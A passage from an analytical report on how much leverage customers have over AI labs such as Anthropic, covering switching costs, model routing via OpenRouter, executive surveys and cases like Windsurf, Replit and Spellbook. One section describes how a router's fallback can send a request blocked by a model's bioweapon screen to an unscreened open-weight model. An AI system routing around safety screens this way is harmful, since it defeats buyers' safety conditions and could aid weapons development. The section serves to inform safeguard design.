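Existing customers have also accounted for much of Anthropic's growth. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means roughly that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. If one of the fastest-growing customers left, Anthropic would lose part of its future growth along with that customer's current revenue, and the times in the table would be too short.

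How much leverage large buyers gain from a slowdown also depends on its cause. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the weaker spending mainly to falling prices for top models. If customers are doing more work at lower prices, a lab's revenue can stall while its computers stay fully used, and the lab could still find another user for the capacity a departing customer frees up. Large buyers would gain much more leverage if demand for the work itself fell.

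### When Anthropic cut off Windsurf

A lab can also cut a customer's access to its models. In spring 2025, news organisations reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a coding editor that competed with Cursor, for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had ended nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic had also not given Windsurf direct access to Claude 4 when it came out in May.

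Anthropic dropped Windsurf as a customer when OpenAI, its main competitor, was about to acquire the company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for customers with whom it expected a lasting relationship. Because other customers were waiting for that capacity, Anthropic gave up little revenue by dropping Windsurf.

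Windsurf already offered other labs' models, so its editor kept working. It looked for Claude capacity from other suppliers, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and promoted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. But some users specifically wanted Claude, and other models were not a substitute for them. Being able to switch models protected Windsurf from a complete shutdown but gave it no real power over Anthropic.

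OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf instead, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. The dispute was about competition and scarce capacity, and neither side asked for a safety condition. It may still affect safety negotiations, because a company that builds on Claude and has seen a competitor lose access in under a week has reason to be careful about what it demands. Short notice periods make it easy for a customer to leave, but this is less of an advantage when the lab can end the customer's access just as quickly.

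### Revenue from customers who break the rules

Anthropic can use the same power to enforce its own rules, but it might lose revenue by doing so. Customers that it identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes's account of its filing. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at least as much as an average top-five customer paid over the same period.

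Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could reduce revenue and growth, but did not say when or by how much. The estimate is not a forecast of what Anthropic will lose, since some of these customers may change their behaviour and stay. Other customers may have broken rules without Anthropic noticing, in which case the true share is higher.

It is also unclear how much of this revenue comes from uses that endanger the public. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of it to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Distillation helps competitors, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop it. Giving up that revenue would therefore be weaker evidence of a commitment to safety than dropping a profitable customer whose use endangered other people.

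Growth makes enforcement cheaper, just as it weakens large buyers. If Anthropic had dropped all the customers it identified, growth of 47% a quarter would have restored its revenue in 12 to 17 days. At 3.5% a month, this would have taken six to nine weeks.

Ordinary shareholders may object to giving up so much revenue, but they have limited power to prevent it. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special class of shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors are therefore freer than most to accept a buyer's safety condition even when meeting it would cost more than losing the buyer, or to refuse a large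 customer that wants fewer safeguards.

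## OpenRouter and automatic routing between models

Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, and model routing makes it easier for them to send their requests to another lab's models. OpenRouter, a marketplace where one account gives access to models from many labs, had 8 million users and 400 models in May 2026. In August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it for more than $8 billion, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026).

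OpenRouter also publishes how many tokens its customers use on each model. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and labs charge by the token. Economists have used this usage data to study how readily customers switch between models, which is otherwise hard to see because labs keep their sales records private.

### How routing works

A program that uses models from several labs normally needs separate code for each lab. OpenRouter accepts requests in one format and converts them to the form each model needs. The developer of the doctor's app can then switch from Claude to a GPT model by changing little more than the model name in the request, although the other switching costs remain.

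The router can choose a model by a rule that the customer writes, such as one based on transcript length, or with a classifier trained to predict which requests a cheap model will handle well. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) cites two designs from earlier research. RouteLLM learns from data on which models' answers people preferred. FrugalGPT uses a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one if the answer looks inadequate.

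An open-weight model also needs a host, a company that runs the model on its computers and sells access. If a host fails or is too busy, OpenRouter automatically tries another host of the same model. OpenRouter leaves the decision to change models to the customer, so it switches only to a model the customer has listed in advance. Companies that run their own routing software write similar rules. An example in LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* sends a request to GPT-6.1 Sol if GPT-6 Luna fails.

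After each request, the router logs which model and host answered, how long the response took and how many tokens it used. The customer can work out its costs from these records, but not whether the answers were good. It has to measure quality separately, perhaps by asking staff to grade a sample, and then adjust the routing rule.

### What a company saves

Suppose a company sends a million requests a month, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 tokens of output, and can use either of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Sol, the most capable, launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Luna, the cheapest, cost $0.20 and $1.20 after a price cut in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

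| How the company sends its requests | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| All to Sol | $25,000 |
| 80% to Luna and 20% to Sol | $5,800 |
| 80% to Luna and 20% to Sol, but Sol redoes 5% of Luna's answers | $6,800 |
| All to Luna | $1,000 |

Routing saves the company more than 70% even if some of Luna's answers are bad. A cascade, which sends every request to Luna first and repeats the failures on Sol, would also save money as long as Luna failed on fewer than 96% of requests. But this assumes that the company can recognise a bad answer at no cost, which is realistic for code that has to pass a test but much less so for a medical summary.

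The easiest requests to move are also worth the least to the lab. In the 80/20 case, the company's 800,000 easy requests bring OpenAI $800 a month, while the 200,000 hard ones bring it $5,000. The company could probably send the easy requests to another lab straight away. In autumn 2026, Willison listed the same prices for GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. But OpenAI would lose only 14% of what the company pays it, so threatening to move just the easy requests gives the company little leverage.

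### How users respond to a new model

The economist Andrey Fradkin studied OpenRouter data from January to April 2025 in *Demand for LLMs* (2025). New models gained users quickly, and their use levelled off within weeks. In the three launches Fradkin examined, some new models mainly took use from competing models, while others mainly attracted new use. Applications commonly used several models at once, but the detailed evidence came from only four applications, too few to estimate what share of the whole market does this.

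A larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), has since replaced this one. It follows OpenRouter to December 2025 and adds records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. For each of six model launches on OpenRouter, it compares use of the new model with use of the five most popular existing models in the 20 days before and after launch.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Rival models such as GPT-4o lost very little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, seemed to add to total use without taking much from any other model. These comparisons can't rule out coincidences, such as a large application joining OpenRouter in the same week.

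If most early users of a new Claude model come from the previous one, a development condition that delays a release by two months might cost Anthropic less than it fears, because those users would still be paying for the older model. The risk is greater if a rival releases a strong model during the delay. The leading lab on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February.

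In the Azure records, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But Demirer and colleagues found that most of these firms put more than 90% of their use on a single model, and concluded that they were mostly experimenting with the others. This is consistent with the high rate of multihoming in the a16z survey, because a firm can test many models and still rely on one.

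The Azure figures probably understate how many firms use several labs, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time. A firm's use of Claude through Amazon, for example, would not appear in the data. The figures may also overstate some firms' independence, since two OpenAI models count as two models but give the firm no alternative to OpenAI.

### Who stays with a model

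In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use. They work for OpenRouter and a16z. Their records of billions of requests showed each request's time, model, host and token count, but not its text. Most of their analysis covers the 13 months to November 2025.

They grouped users by the month in which they started using a model and counted how many used it in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The exceptions included people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% of whom were still using that model five months later. Far fewer people in later groups stayed. With GPT-4o mini, only the group that started at its launch in July 2024 stayed.

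Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. Their explanation is that a new model is sometimes the first to do a particular job well, and the users who need that job done build their systems around it. This is plausible, but early users may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to the model; for example, they might be more serious developers. Without the text of the requests, the study can't separate the two explanations.

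The 40% is also a poor measure of how much business a lab keeps. A user who sent a thousand requests a day in May and one request in October still counts as retained. Users who leave can also return, as some of DeepSeek's did. If a customer left a lab over a safety condition and later returned without it, the lab would have lost less than it first seemed to.

### How users respond to price

*State of AI* also compares models' prices with how much people use them, and concludes that demand is relatively insensitive to price. Its trendline implies that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use.

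This is weak evidence of how customers would respond if a lab changed its price, because expensive models are usually better. In the study's data, people used Claude Sonnet 4 about 45% more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though it cost about 13 times as much (about $1.94 per million tokens, compared with about $0.15). People chose Claude for its quality, and such differences in quality hide much of the effect of price when comparing different models.

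A better method is to hold the model constant. Demirer and colleagues did this with open-weight models, which many hosts offer at different prices. Without controls for the model, a 10% lower price was associated with about 6% more use. When they compared hosts of the same model on the same day, and allowed for lasting differences between hosts, the figure was about 12%. Part of this response comes from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper hosts when customers let it choose. Two hosts of the same model are also much closer substitutes than Claude and GPT, so the 12% figure doesn't measure how many customers a lab would lose to a rival by raising its price.

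A sale in summer 2026 gives more direct evidence about labs. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. OpenAI also cut its list prices on 30 July, which brought the total discount to 60% for Terra, the mid-range version, and 90% for Luna. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day as the other two but had no discount then, rose only 11%.

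Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other labs' shares. Most of those labs, though not Anthropic, handled more tokens than before, but their shares fell because the total grew faster.

About 32% of the customers who used Terra or Luna during the sale used one of them again in the next six days. However, OpenAI's list-price cuts were still in effect, so Luna cost 80% less than at launch.

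These results also matter for a lab deciding whether to refuse a large buyer's safety condition. If the buyer left, the lab could cut its prices to fill the freed capacity, but it would earn less on each token. If it cut list prices, its existing customers would pay less too.

### Tokens and spending

OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to Nagle and Yue (2025). Its customers also chose a service designed for switching, so they probably change models more readily than a bank that has spent a year getting one lab's model through its security review. Evidence from OpenRouter is therefore more useful for studying what customers do when switching is easy than for estimating how easy it is for most companies.

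Token counts are also a poor measure of what a lab earns. Nagle and Yue found that closed models, which are available only through their labs or licensed hosts, handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and cost on average six times as much as open ones. At those average prices, closed models received about 96% of the spending.

By August 2026, the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open, and Axios reported that Anthropic had no model in the top ten. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew 47% that quarter. A lab that judged its risk of losing customers by OpenRouter's rankings would have greatly overestimated it.

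### The same model on different hosts

Hosts can run the same model differently, so switching between hosts, like switching between models, can change the quality of the answers, even though the model's name stays the same. Some hosts, for example, store a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, which can make its answers worse.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, sent the same tasks to different hosts of six open-weight models. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B got 40% right on its worst host and 75% on its best. Prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. More expensive hosts were usually faster but no more accurate. On one host, Llama 3.3 70B performed almost normally on general-knowledge questions but very poorly on multi-step reasoning, so a customer that tested only general knowledge would have missed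 the problem.

Some of the tests were small, but the researchers also ran larger ones and repeated the measurements after 13 and 43 days. Over the first 13 days, prices rarely changed, but the cheapest host that was both accurate and reliable changed in 4 of 17 comparisons, usually because a host had become unavailable or had recovered.

Li and colleagues, who work for AI Ping, a service that connects customers with many hosts, found large differences in speed and in how hosts report errors. They also say that safety wrappers, the filters a host puts around a model, can vary. Routing would have cut the cost of one model, Qwen3-32B, by 37.8% compared with buying it directly from its developer.

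Neither study tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests equally well on every host. But if a host can halve a model's maths score while keeping the model's name the same, the results of a safety evaluation on one host may not hold on another. A buyer that relies on an outside evaluation of an open-weight model should ask which host the evaluators used.

### How a fallback gets around a safety condition

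Suppose a university buys a research assistant from an application builder and requires the underlying model to screen for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. The builder chooses Claude, which has such a screen, but also lists an open-weight model without one as a fallback during outages.

A student then asks a question that Claude's screen blocks. The router treats the refusal as a failure and sends the question to the open-weight model, which answers it. The student may never know that a different model replied. Anthropic has kept its promises, but the builder may have unknowingly broken its agreement with the university.

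According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error can trigger a fallback to the next listed model by default, including a refusal by a moderation filter. Its example lists Claude Sonnet first and MythoMax 13B, a small open-weight model, second. A refusal that the model writes as a normal answer is not an error, so it presumably wouldn't trigger the fallback.

When OpenRouter switches models, its response names the model that answered, and the customer pays that model's price. But nobody has to approve the switch, and the customer will find out only if it checks the records.

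A simple count could also mislead. Suppose that in a month of a million requests, Claude is unavailable for 3,000 and its screen blocks 200. The builder could truthfully report that Claude answered 99.7% of requests, but the other 0.3% would include all 200 blocked requests, which the university's condition was meant to stop.

Anthropic offers a narrower kind of fallback. Its *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier blocks a request to some Claude models, Anthropic can retry the request on another Claude model. An outage doesn't trigger a retry. By default, the type of risk determines the fallback model, but some types have no recommended alternative, so the refusal stands. The response marks where one model took over from another.

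Sending a refused request to another model is not always unsafe. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to that model's capability, and a weaker model may be able to answer a blocked question about computer security without giving an attacker much help. Classifiers also block harmless work by mistake. A buyer could reasonably allow a second model to answer after some refusals, as long as the condition covers that model too.

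### Writing safety into the list of permitted models

A buyer can prevent many of these problems with a list of permitted models. OpenRouter lets an organisation restrict its staff and software to certain models and hosts. If several lists apply to a request, OpenRouter allows only models that are on all of them and rejects requests for anything else, so a team can narrow the organisation's list but not extend it. OpenAI similarly lets customers control which of its own models each project can use.

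The university could require the builder to use such a list and to add a model only if it meets the safety condition. For each model, the list would name the exact version, the permitted hosts and the evaluation that justified its inclusion. The builder could still fall back to another model during an outage, but only to one on the list. It would also have to decide which refusals should be final, because the list doesn't stop one permitted model from answering a question that another refused.

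An empty list on OpenRouter allows every model, and a new set of restrictions does nothing until an administrator assigns it to someone. OpenRouter's fallback example uses a model name that ends in "latest" instead of a version number. If a buyer permits a name like that, a new model could start answering requests before anyone has checked that it meets the condition.

A buyer can also use its list to impose a condition on how models are developed, without negotiating or signing an agreement with any lab. It could permit only models that an outside body tested before release. Routing makes this easy to enforce, because if a lab hadn't arranged the test, the router would send the buyer's requests to one that had.

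The list may still be expensive. Suppose the company in the earlier example adopts this rule, and Sol and Terra qualify but Luna does not. Terra cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens after the July price cut. Sending easy requests to Terra instead of Luna would raise the company's monthly bill by $7,200, from $5,800 to $13,000.

OpenAI would have no financial reason to get Luna tested for this company, since it earns more while Luna is off the list. A rival lab with an equally cheap model would have one, because it could win the 800,000 easy requests. But at Luna's prices those requests would bring in only $800 a month, which is unlikely to pay for an evaluation. If a thousand similar companies used the same list, their easy requests would together be worth $9.6 million a year.

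## What it costs a company to change model

Changing labs takes more work than putting a new model's name in requests, and the amount varies widely. *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the coding app Replit recently moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI with a few hours of code changes and a few days of work on its products. But in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, 56% of executives said they would need at least six months to move their core AI systems to another vendor.

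Replit could threaten to leave next week. A buyer that needs six months gives the lab half a year to find other customers.

### The parts of the cost

Suppose the developer of the doctor's app wants to move from Claude to a GPT model. The app now also has an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses other software. It files each summary in the patient's record.

| Part of the cost | What the developer would have to do | Does routing software remove it? |
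|---|---|---|
| Connection | Convert requests and answers to OpenAI's format | Almost entirely |
| Prompts | Rewrite the instructions it adjusted to Claude | No |
| Tests | Have doctors check a sample of the new summaries | No, but it makes side-by-side trials easier |
| Fine-tuning | Repeat any extra training on the hospitals' records | No |
| Agent tools | Check that the new model files summaries correctly | Only the differences in format |
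| Security approval | Get each clinic to accept OpenAI as a supplier | No, and the router may need approval too |
| Staff habits | Retrain its programmers, if they change coding assistant as well | No |
| Committed spending | Pay for any minimum it promised Anthropic and won't use | No |

Sri Lanka Telecom's head of AI and data told the IBM Institute for Business Value that his team was constantly reworking its software because cloud companies changed their models and services so often. The team built a routing layer, a gateway between its applications and the models, and can now change models with little effect on the applications.

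Prompts are harder to move. The website State of AI (unrelated to the OpenRouter study of the same name) quotes a technology chief whose company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI: "Changing models is now a task that can take a lot of engineering." Rewriting one prompt might take an afternoon, but checking that the new version works as well can take much longer, especially if only an expert, such as a doctor, can judge the answer.

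Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples, used to be a bigger obstacle to switching. A company can take its prompts to another lab, but it usually can't take a fine-tuned version of a closed model. Wang and colleagues found that large firms have moved away from fine-tuning and now rely more on prompts and routing, which should make it easier for them to switch.

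How much security approval a new model needs depends on the industry and on what the company has already approved. The IBM Institute for Business Value notes that a new model can trigger new validation, audits and compliance checks at banks and drug companies. A bank that already uses GPT for customer service has probably approved OpenAI as a supplier, but it would still have to validate GPT for fraud detection.

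Labs try to influence staff habits before they form. Atomicwork, which automates IT support, is training new engineers on OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, because it received free credits from OpenAI and one of Atomicwork's investors. Parekh reports that Atomicwork still expects to spend about $2 million on Anthropic's Claude Code this year, but expects its Codex spending to rise from almost nothing to almost $300,000. OpenAI also offered DataCamp, a large Anthropic customer, 40% off its models if DataCamp's staff also switched to Codex. If DataCamp accepts, leaving OpenAI later would mean retraining its programmers and losing the discount.

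Unlike most switching costs, committed spending falls to zero on a known date. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* says Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once a customer has used up the tokens it bought, while OpenAI is more flexible. A customer at that point has no unused commitment to lose and faces a higher price if it stays. Leaving costs least then, so it is a good time to ask for a safety condition.

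### What executives say about switching

Several surveys have asked companies about changing AI suppliers. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) reports one by Zapier, which connects business apps. Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and managing AI applications, commissioned another from Harris Poll. The headline results of both seem to conflict with IBM's.

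| Survey | Who answered | Main results on switching | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanigan (Zapier) | 542 US executives and decision-makers whose organisations pay an AI vendor, January–February 2026 | 89% thought they could switch vendors within four weeks; 58% of those who had tried said it failed or took much more effort than expected | Sells software that links apps to different labs' models |
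| IBM Institute for Business Value | 1,000 senior executives in 16 geographies, February–April 2026 | 71% said switching their main vendor or model today would be difficult; 75% of those who had switched or tried to in the past two years said it was | Sells cloud software, mainframes and consulting |
| Dataiku | 600 chief information officers worldwide | 55% had changed language models at least once, mainly to save money | Sells a platform for managing several models |
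| Wang and colleagues (a16z) | Executives at 100 large companies, published January 2026 | 81% were using or testing three or more model families, but switching costs were rising | Invests in OpenAI |

Flanigan presents the 58% of attempted switchers who had trouble as a correction to the optimistic 89% of executives who expected to be able to switch within four weeks, but many executives were in both groups. Two-thirds of the executives had tried to switch, so those who had trouble make up 38% of the whole sample. Only 11% of the sample did not expect to manage a switch within four weeks, so at least 27% had a difficult migration and still thought they could do another in a month.

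That is plausible, because a project can take twice the expected effort and still finish in three weeks. The 58% also combines migrations that failed with migrations that succeeded after extra work. The difference matters to the lab being replaced, which loses the customer if the migration succeeds, even with the extra work.

The surveys also asked about different things. An "AI vendor" in Zapier's survey could be a lab or the supplier of a note-taking app. IBM's six-month figure is about core systems and applications, and 57% of the executives it surveyed said that replacing a core model would require major decoupling or a complete rebuild. A chief information officer whose company had moved one chatbot to a new model could truthfully tell Dataiku that the company had changed models, and also tell IBM that changing the model in its fraud detection system would be very hard.

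Executives may not know what it would cost to change model. Only 9% of those in IBM's survey said they had an excellent understanding of what their AI depended on. Experience doesn't seem to change their opinion much, since 71% expected switching to be difficult and 75% found it difficult in practice.

Zapier, IBM and Dataiku all gain if customers believe that switching is desirable but hard to do without help. Flanigan recommends Zapier throughout the article, and the IBM report recommends mainframes for critical work. The IBM survey's most useful result, which doesn't help to sell anything, is that fragmentation within the organisation ranked first among the reasons companies use several AI vendors, and a deliberate plan to reduce risk ranked last. A company with several vendors therefore often has no tested alternative.

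Wang and colleagues base their claim that switching costs are rising partly on which models companies use. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers in the survey had one of its two newest models in production, while many of OpenAI's customers stayed with older ones that worked "well enough". This is weak evidence, since a company may keep an old model because it is satisfied with it rather than because replacing it would be expensive.

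### Customers who left for a discount

Companies' behavior is better evidence than executives' expectations. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reported that in May 2026, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at Rippling, an HR software company, while OpenAI's handled 16%. By October, according to Parekh's account of the same report, OpenAI's share had risen to 52% and Anthropic's had fallen to 18%. Rippling wanted to cut costs, and its chief executive said OpenAI was cheaper.

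Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic. But Anthropic would not renew an earlier discount unless Replit promised to spend more, and OpenAI offered more than 30% off on a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit saves at least $30 million a year compared with OpenAI's usual prices, far more than the few days of work would cost. Parekh adds that the switch took less time than Replit had spent negotiating its earlier contract with Anthropic.

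Replit's threat to leave was highly credible, but Anthropic let it leave rather than renew its discount. Even $200 million a year from Replit would have been only 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and renewing the discount might have encouraged other customers to ask for one. If Replit couldn't keep a discount it already had, it would have had little chance of changing how Anthropic releases its models.

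OpenAI's offer would also have made it harder for Replit to bargain over safety. Suppose Replit had asked Anthropic for outside testing of every model, and Anthropic had agreed. Replit could still have saved a lot of money by moving to OpenAI, so Anthropic would have had no reason to think that agreeing would keep Replit as a customer. A threat to leave works only if the lab believes the buyer would stay once it agreed. When a rival offers 30% off, the lab will find that hard to believe unless the buyer values the condition more than the discount.

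### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order that banned any foreign national from using them, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to turn both models off for everyone in order to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

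The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 forced customers to change model, but it is a weak test of switching costs. It came three days after launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and few companies could have rewritten their prompts or retrained their staff in that time. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before. They needed no new contract or security approval, and Anthropic kept their business.

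What customers did must be inferred from later evidence. Spellbook, a legal software company, clearly used Fable after it came back. Anthropic's customer story *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude* describes the company's engineers using Fable to plan their code and as a standard for judging other models, which they could hardly have set up in the three days before the withdrawal.

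Most spending did not move to Fable, however. The business newsletter The Peak reported that Fable accounted for only 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools two months after its release, though customers had been able to use it for about six weeks of that time. Price is the most likely reason. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) described customers choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. Some companies may have avoided Fable because they feared another withdrawal, but the spending figures don't distinguish this from the effect of price.

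OpenAI gained customers that summer. Ramp data reported by CIO Dive showed Anthropic passing it in business adoption for the first time in April, but by August *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) described a shift back. OpenAI also cut its prices in July, so the shift can't simply be credited to the export order. Ramp counts a company that pays both labs as a customer of each, so one lab can gain adopters without the other losing any.

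The episode is a rough test of what a delayed release would cost, but it provides little evidence of how hard it is to leave Anthropic. A buyer that wanted a few weeks of outside testing before each release would be asking for a delay about as long as this withdrawal, with far more notice. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by nearly half in the three months that began on 1 July, though it might have grown faster without the interruption.

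### Spellbook's move to OpenAI

Spellbook had much more work to undo. Its software edits contracts inside Microsoft Word for 5,000 customers, and according to Anthropic's story, Claude-powered agents reviewed about 530,000 contracts a month. Contract review alone used about 15 agent configurations, each matched to one part of the job. Yet in November 2026, Forbes reported that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

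Two of Spellbook's earlier decisions probably made changing models easier. It tried fine-tuning and abandoned it, so it had no customised model to leave behind. It also put most of its effort into the software around the model, which its chief executive, Scott Stevenson, calls the harness. Much of that work deals with Word's formatting rules, which are the same whichever lab's model is used. Spellbook also advertises that its product gives law firms access to Claude, GPT-5 and other models.

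Testing would have been a bigger job. In one of its checks, Spellbook runs the same review on the same contract ten times and measures how consistently the model finds the problems. Doing this with 100 contracts for each of its 15 configurations would take 15,000 reviews, or about 3% of what its agents handle in a month. The computing is affordable, but deciding which answers are good takes expert time.

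Spellbook had already done much of that work, but in a way that favours Claude. Fable proposes the criteria, legal experts review them, and the engineers then look for the models that come closest to Fable's behaviour. A GPT model that reviewed contracts equally well but in a different style could get a lower score. To test it fairly, Spellbook might have to rewrite some of the criteria. The company also measures how often lawyers accept the software's suggestions, a test that works for any lab's model.

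Spellbook kept building on Claude for at least four months after Anthropic became a competitor. Anthropic launched its legal plugin on 2 February, according to *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI (2026 Guide)*, a page on Spellbook's own website (Pajkovic, 2026), and Spellbook was still using Claude when Fable came out in June. The delay in leaving could reflect switching costs, but Spellbook's engineers also thought Claude was the best model for the work, which could have been reason enough to stay.

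The move did not solve the problem of depending on a competitor either. On 17 September, OpenAI released Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 for legal work (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*), so the main alternative to Anthropic now competes with Spellbook too. Spellbook might turn to Google or an open-weight model next, but each further move requires another round of tests.

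A buyer can also lose access to an alternative supplier because of who owns the buyer. After SpaceX, which has its own Grok models, bought Cursor, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). OpenAI announced this on 28 August, giving Cursor 76 days' notice, compared with the five days or less that Anthropic gave Windsurf. The announcement greatly weakens any threat by Cursor to move from Anthropic to OpenAI.

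### Whether agents raise the cost

A new model is harder to test when it runs an agent, because small differences in accuracy compound over a long task. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and its replacement 98%, few people would notice the difference in a single answer. Over 50 steps, however, the first model would complete the task without a mistake 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and the second only 36% (0.98⁵⁰). These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one, so they exaggerate the gap, but they show why a company would have to test whole tasks.

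Spellbook's engineers similarly say that editing five related documents is easy for an agent, editing 20 is harder, and editing 20 while taking account of a thousand others is harder still. A model that does well on single contracts could therefore fail on a large deal.

But Replit and Rippling both switched quickly, and they use models for coding, one of the main uses of agents. Code is easier to check than a contract because a programmer can run it and automatic tests can catch many mistakes overnight. Labs also help customers switch. One start-up told The Information that OpenAI's engineers and salespeople joined a shared chat channel to fix problems with Codex as they came up.

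Agents therefore seem to raise switching costs mainly where people have to judge the results, as in law or medicine. Better automatic tests could lower those costs. A company that lets an agent act with little supervision will need such tests even if it never changes labs.

### Which buyers can credibly threaten to leave

Coding companies that resell model access can make the most credible threats to switch. They have automatic tests, and their profit depends on the difference between what users pay them and what they pay for tokens. Large technology companies with their own models are also in a strong position. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) described Microsoft replacing other labs' models with its own to save money. In October, *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reported that both companies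 wanted to rely less on outside AI.

A bank with a model built deep into its fraud detection system can't credibly threaten to remove it next month, but it can threaten to give its next project, which has little switching cost yet, to another lab. This threat puts less of the lab's current revenue at risk, though in a fast-growing market the next project may be larger than the last one.

The buyers that can switch most easily are probably not the ones most likely to ask for safety. In Parekh's examples, customers switched for lower prices, free credits or better support. A hospital or a bank has regulators to satisfy and more to lose from a harmful answer, but it also has more to recheck before it can switch.

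Such a buyer could pay to keep a second model tested and approved. In IBM's survey, 72% of executives said they would accept a 20% increase in costs to keep several AI vendors if it gave them more strategic freedom. For a company that spends $10 million a year on models, that is $2 million. But executives can say this in a survey without spending anything, and Rippling and Replit, which were spending their own money, went to the lab that charged less.

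## Amazon and Google as Anthropic's distributors, investors and suppliers

A bank that can't credibly threaten to leave Anthropic might hope that a larger company, such as Amazon or Google, would ask for safety on its behalf. Both companies sell Claude to their cloud customers, own part of Anthropic, supply much of its computing power and sell competing models. Anthropic told investors that selling through the clouds brings it customers on a scale that no single company could easily match. But it also warned that relying on a few partners creates conflicts of interest and could harm its access to computing, according to Long Yue.

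### Nearly half of Anthropic's sales

Cloud marketplaces carried 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That last figure includes Microsoft's cloud, so the share that went through Amazon and Google may have fallen slightly. Combining these shares with the revenue figures that Rijo (2026) gives in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* shows how fast the amounts grew:

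| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Sales through cloud marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41m | 11% | $5m |
| 2024 | $386m | 32% | $124m |
| 2025 | $4.6bn | 47% | $2.2bn |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3bn | 48% | $7.8bn |

Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales. At the same rate, the fees for the first half of 2026 would be about $1.3 billion.

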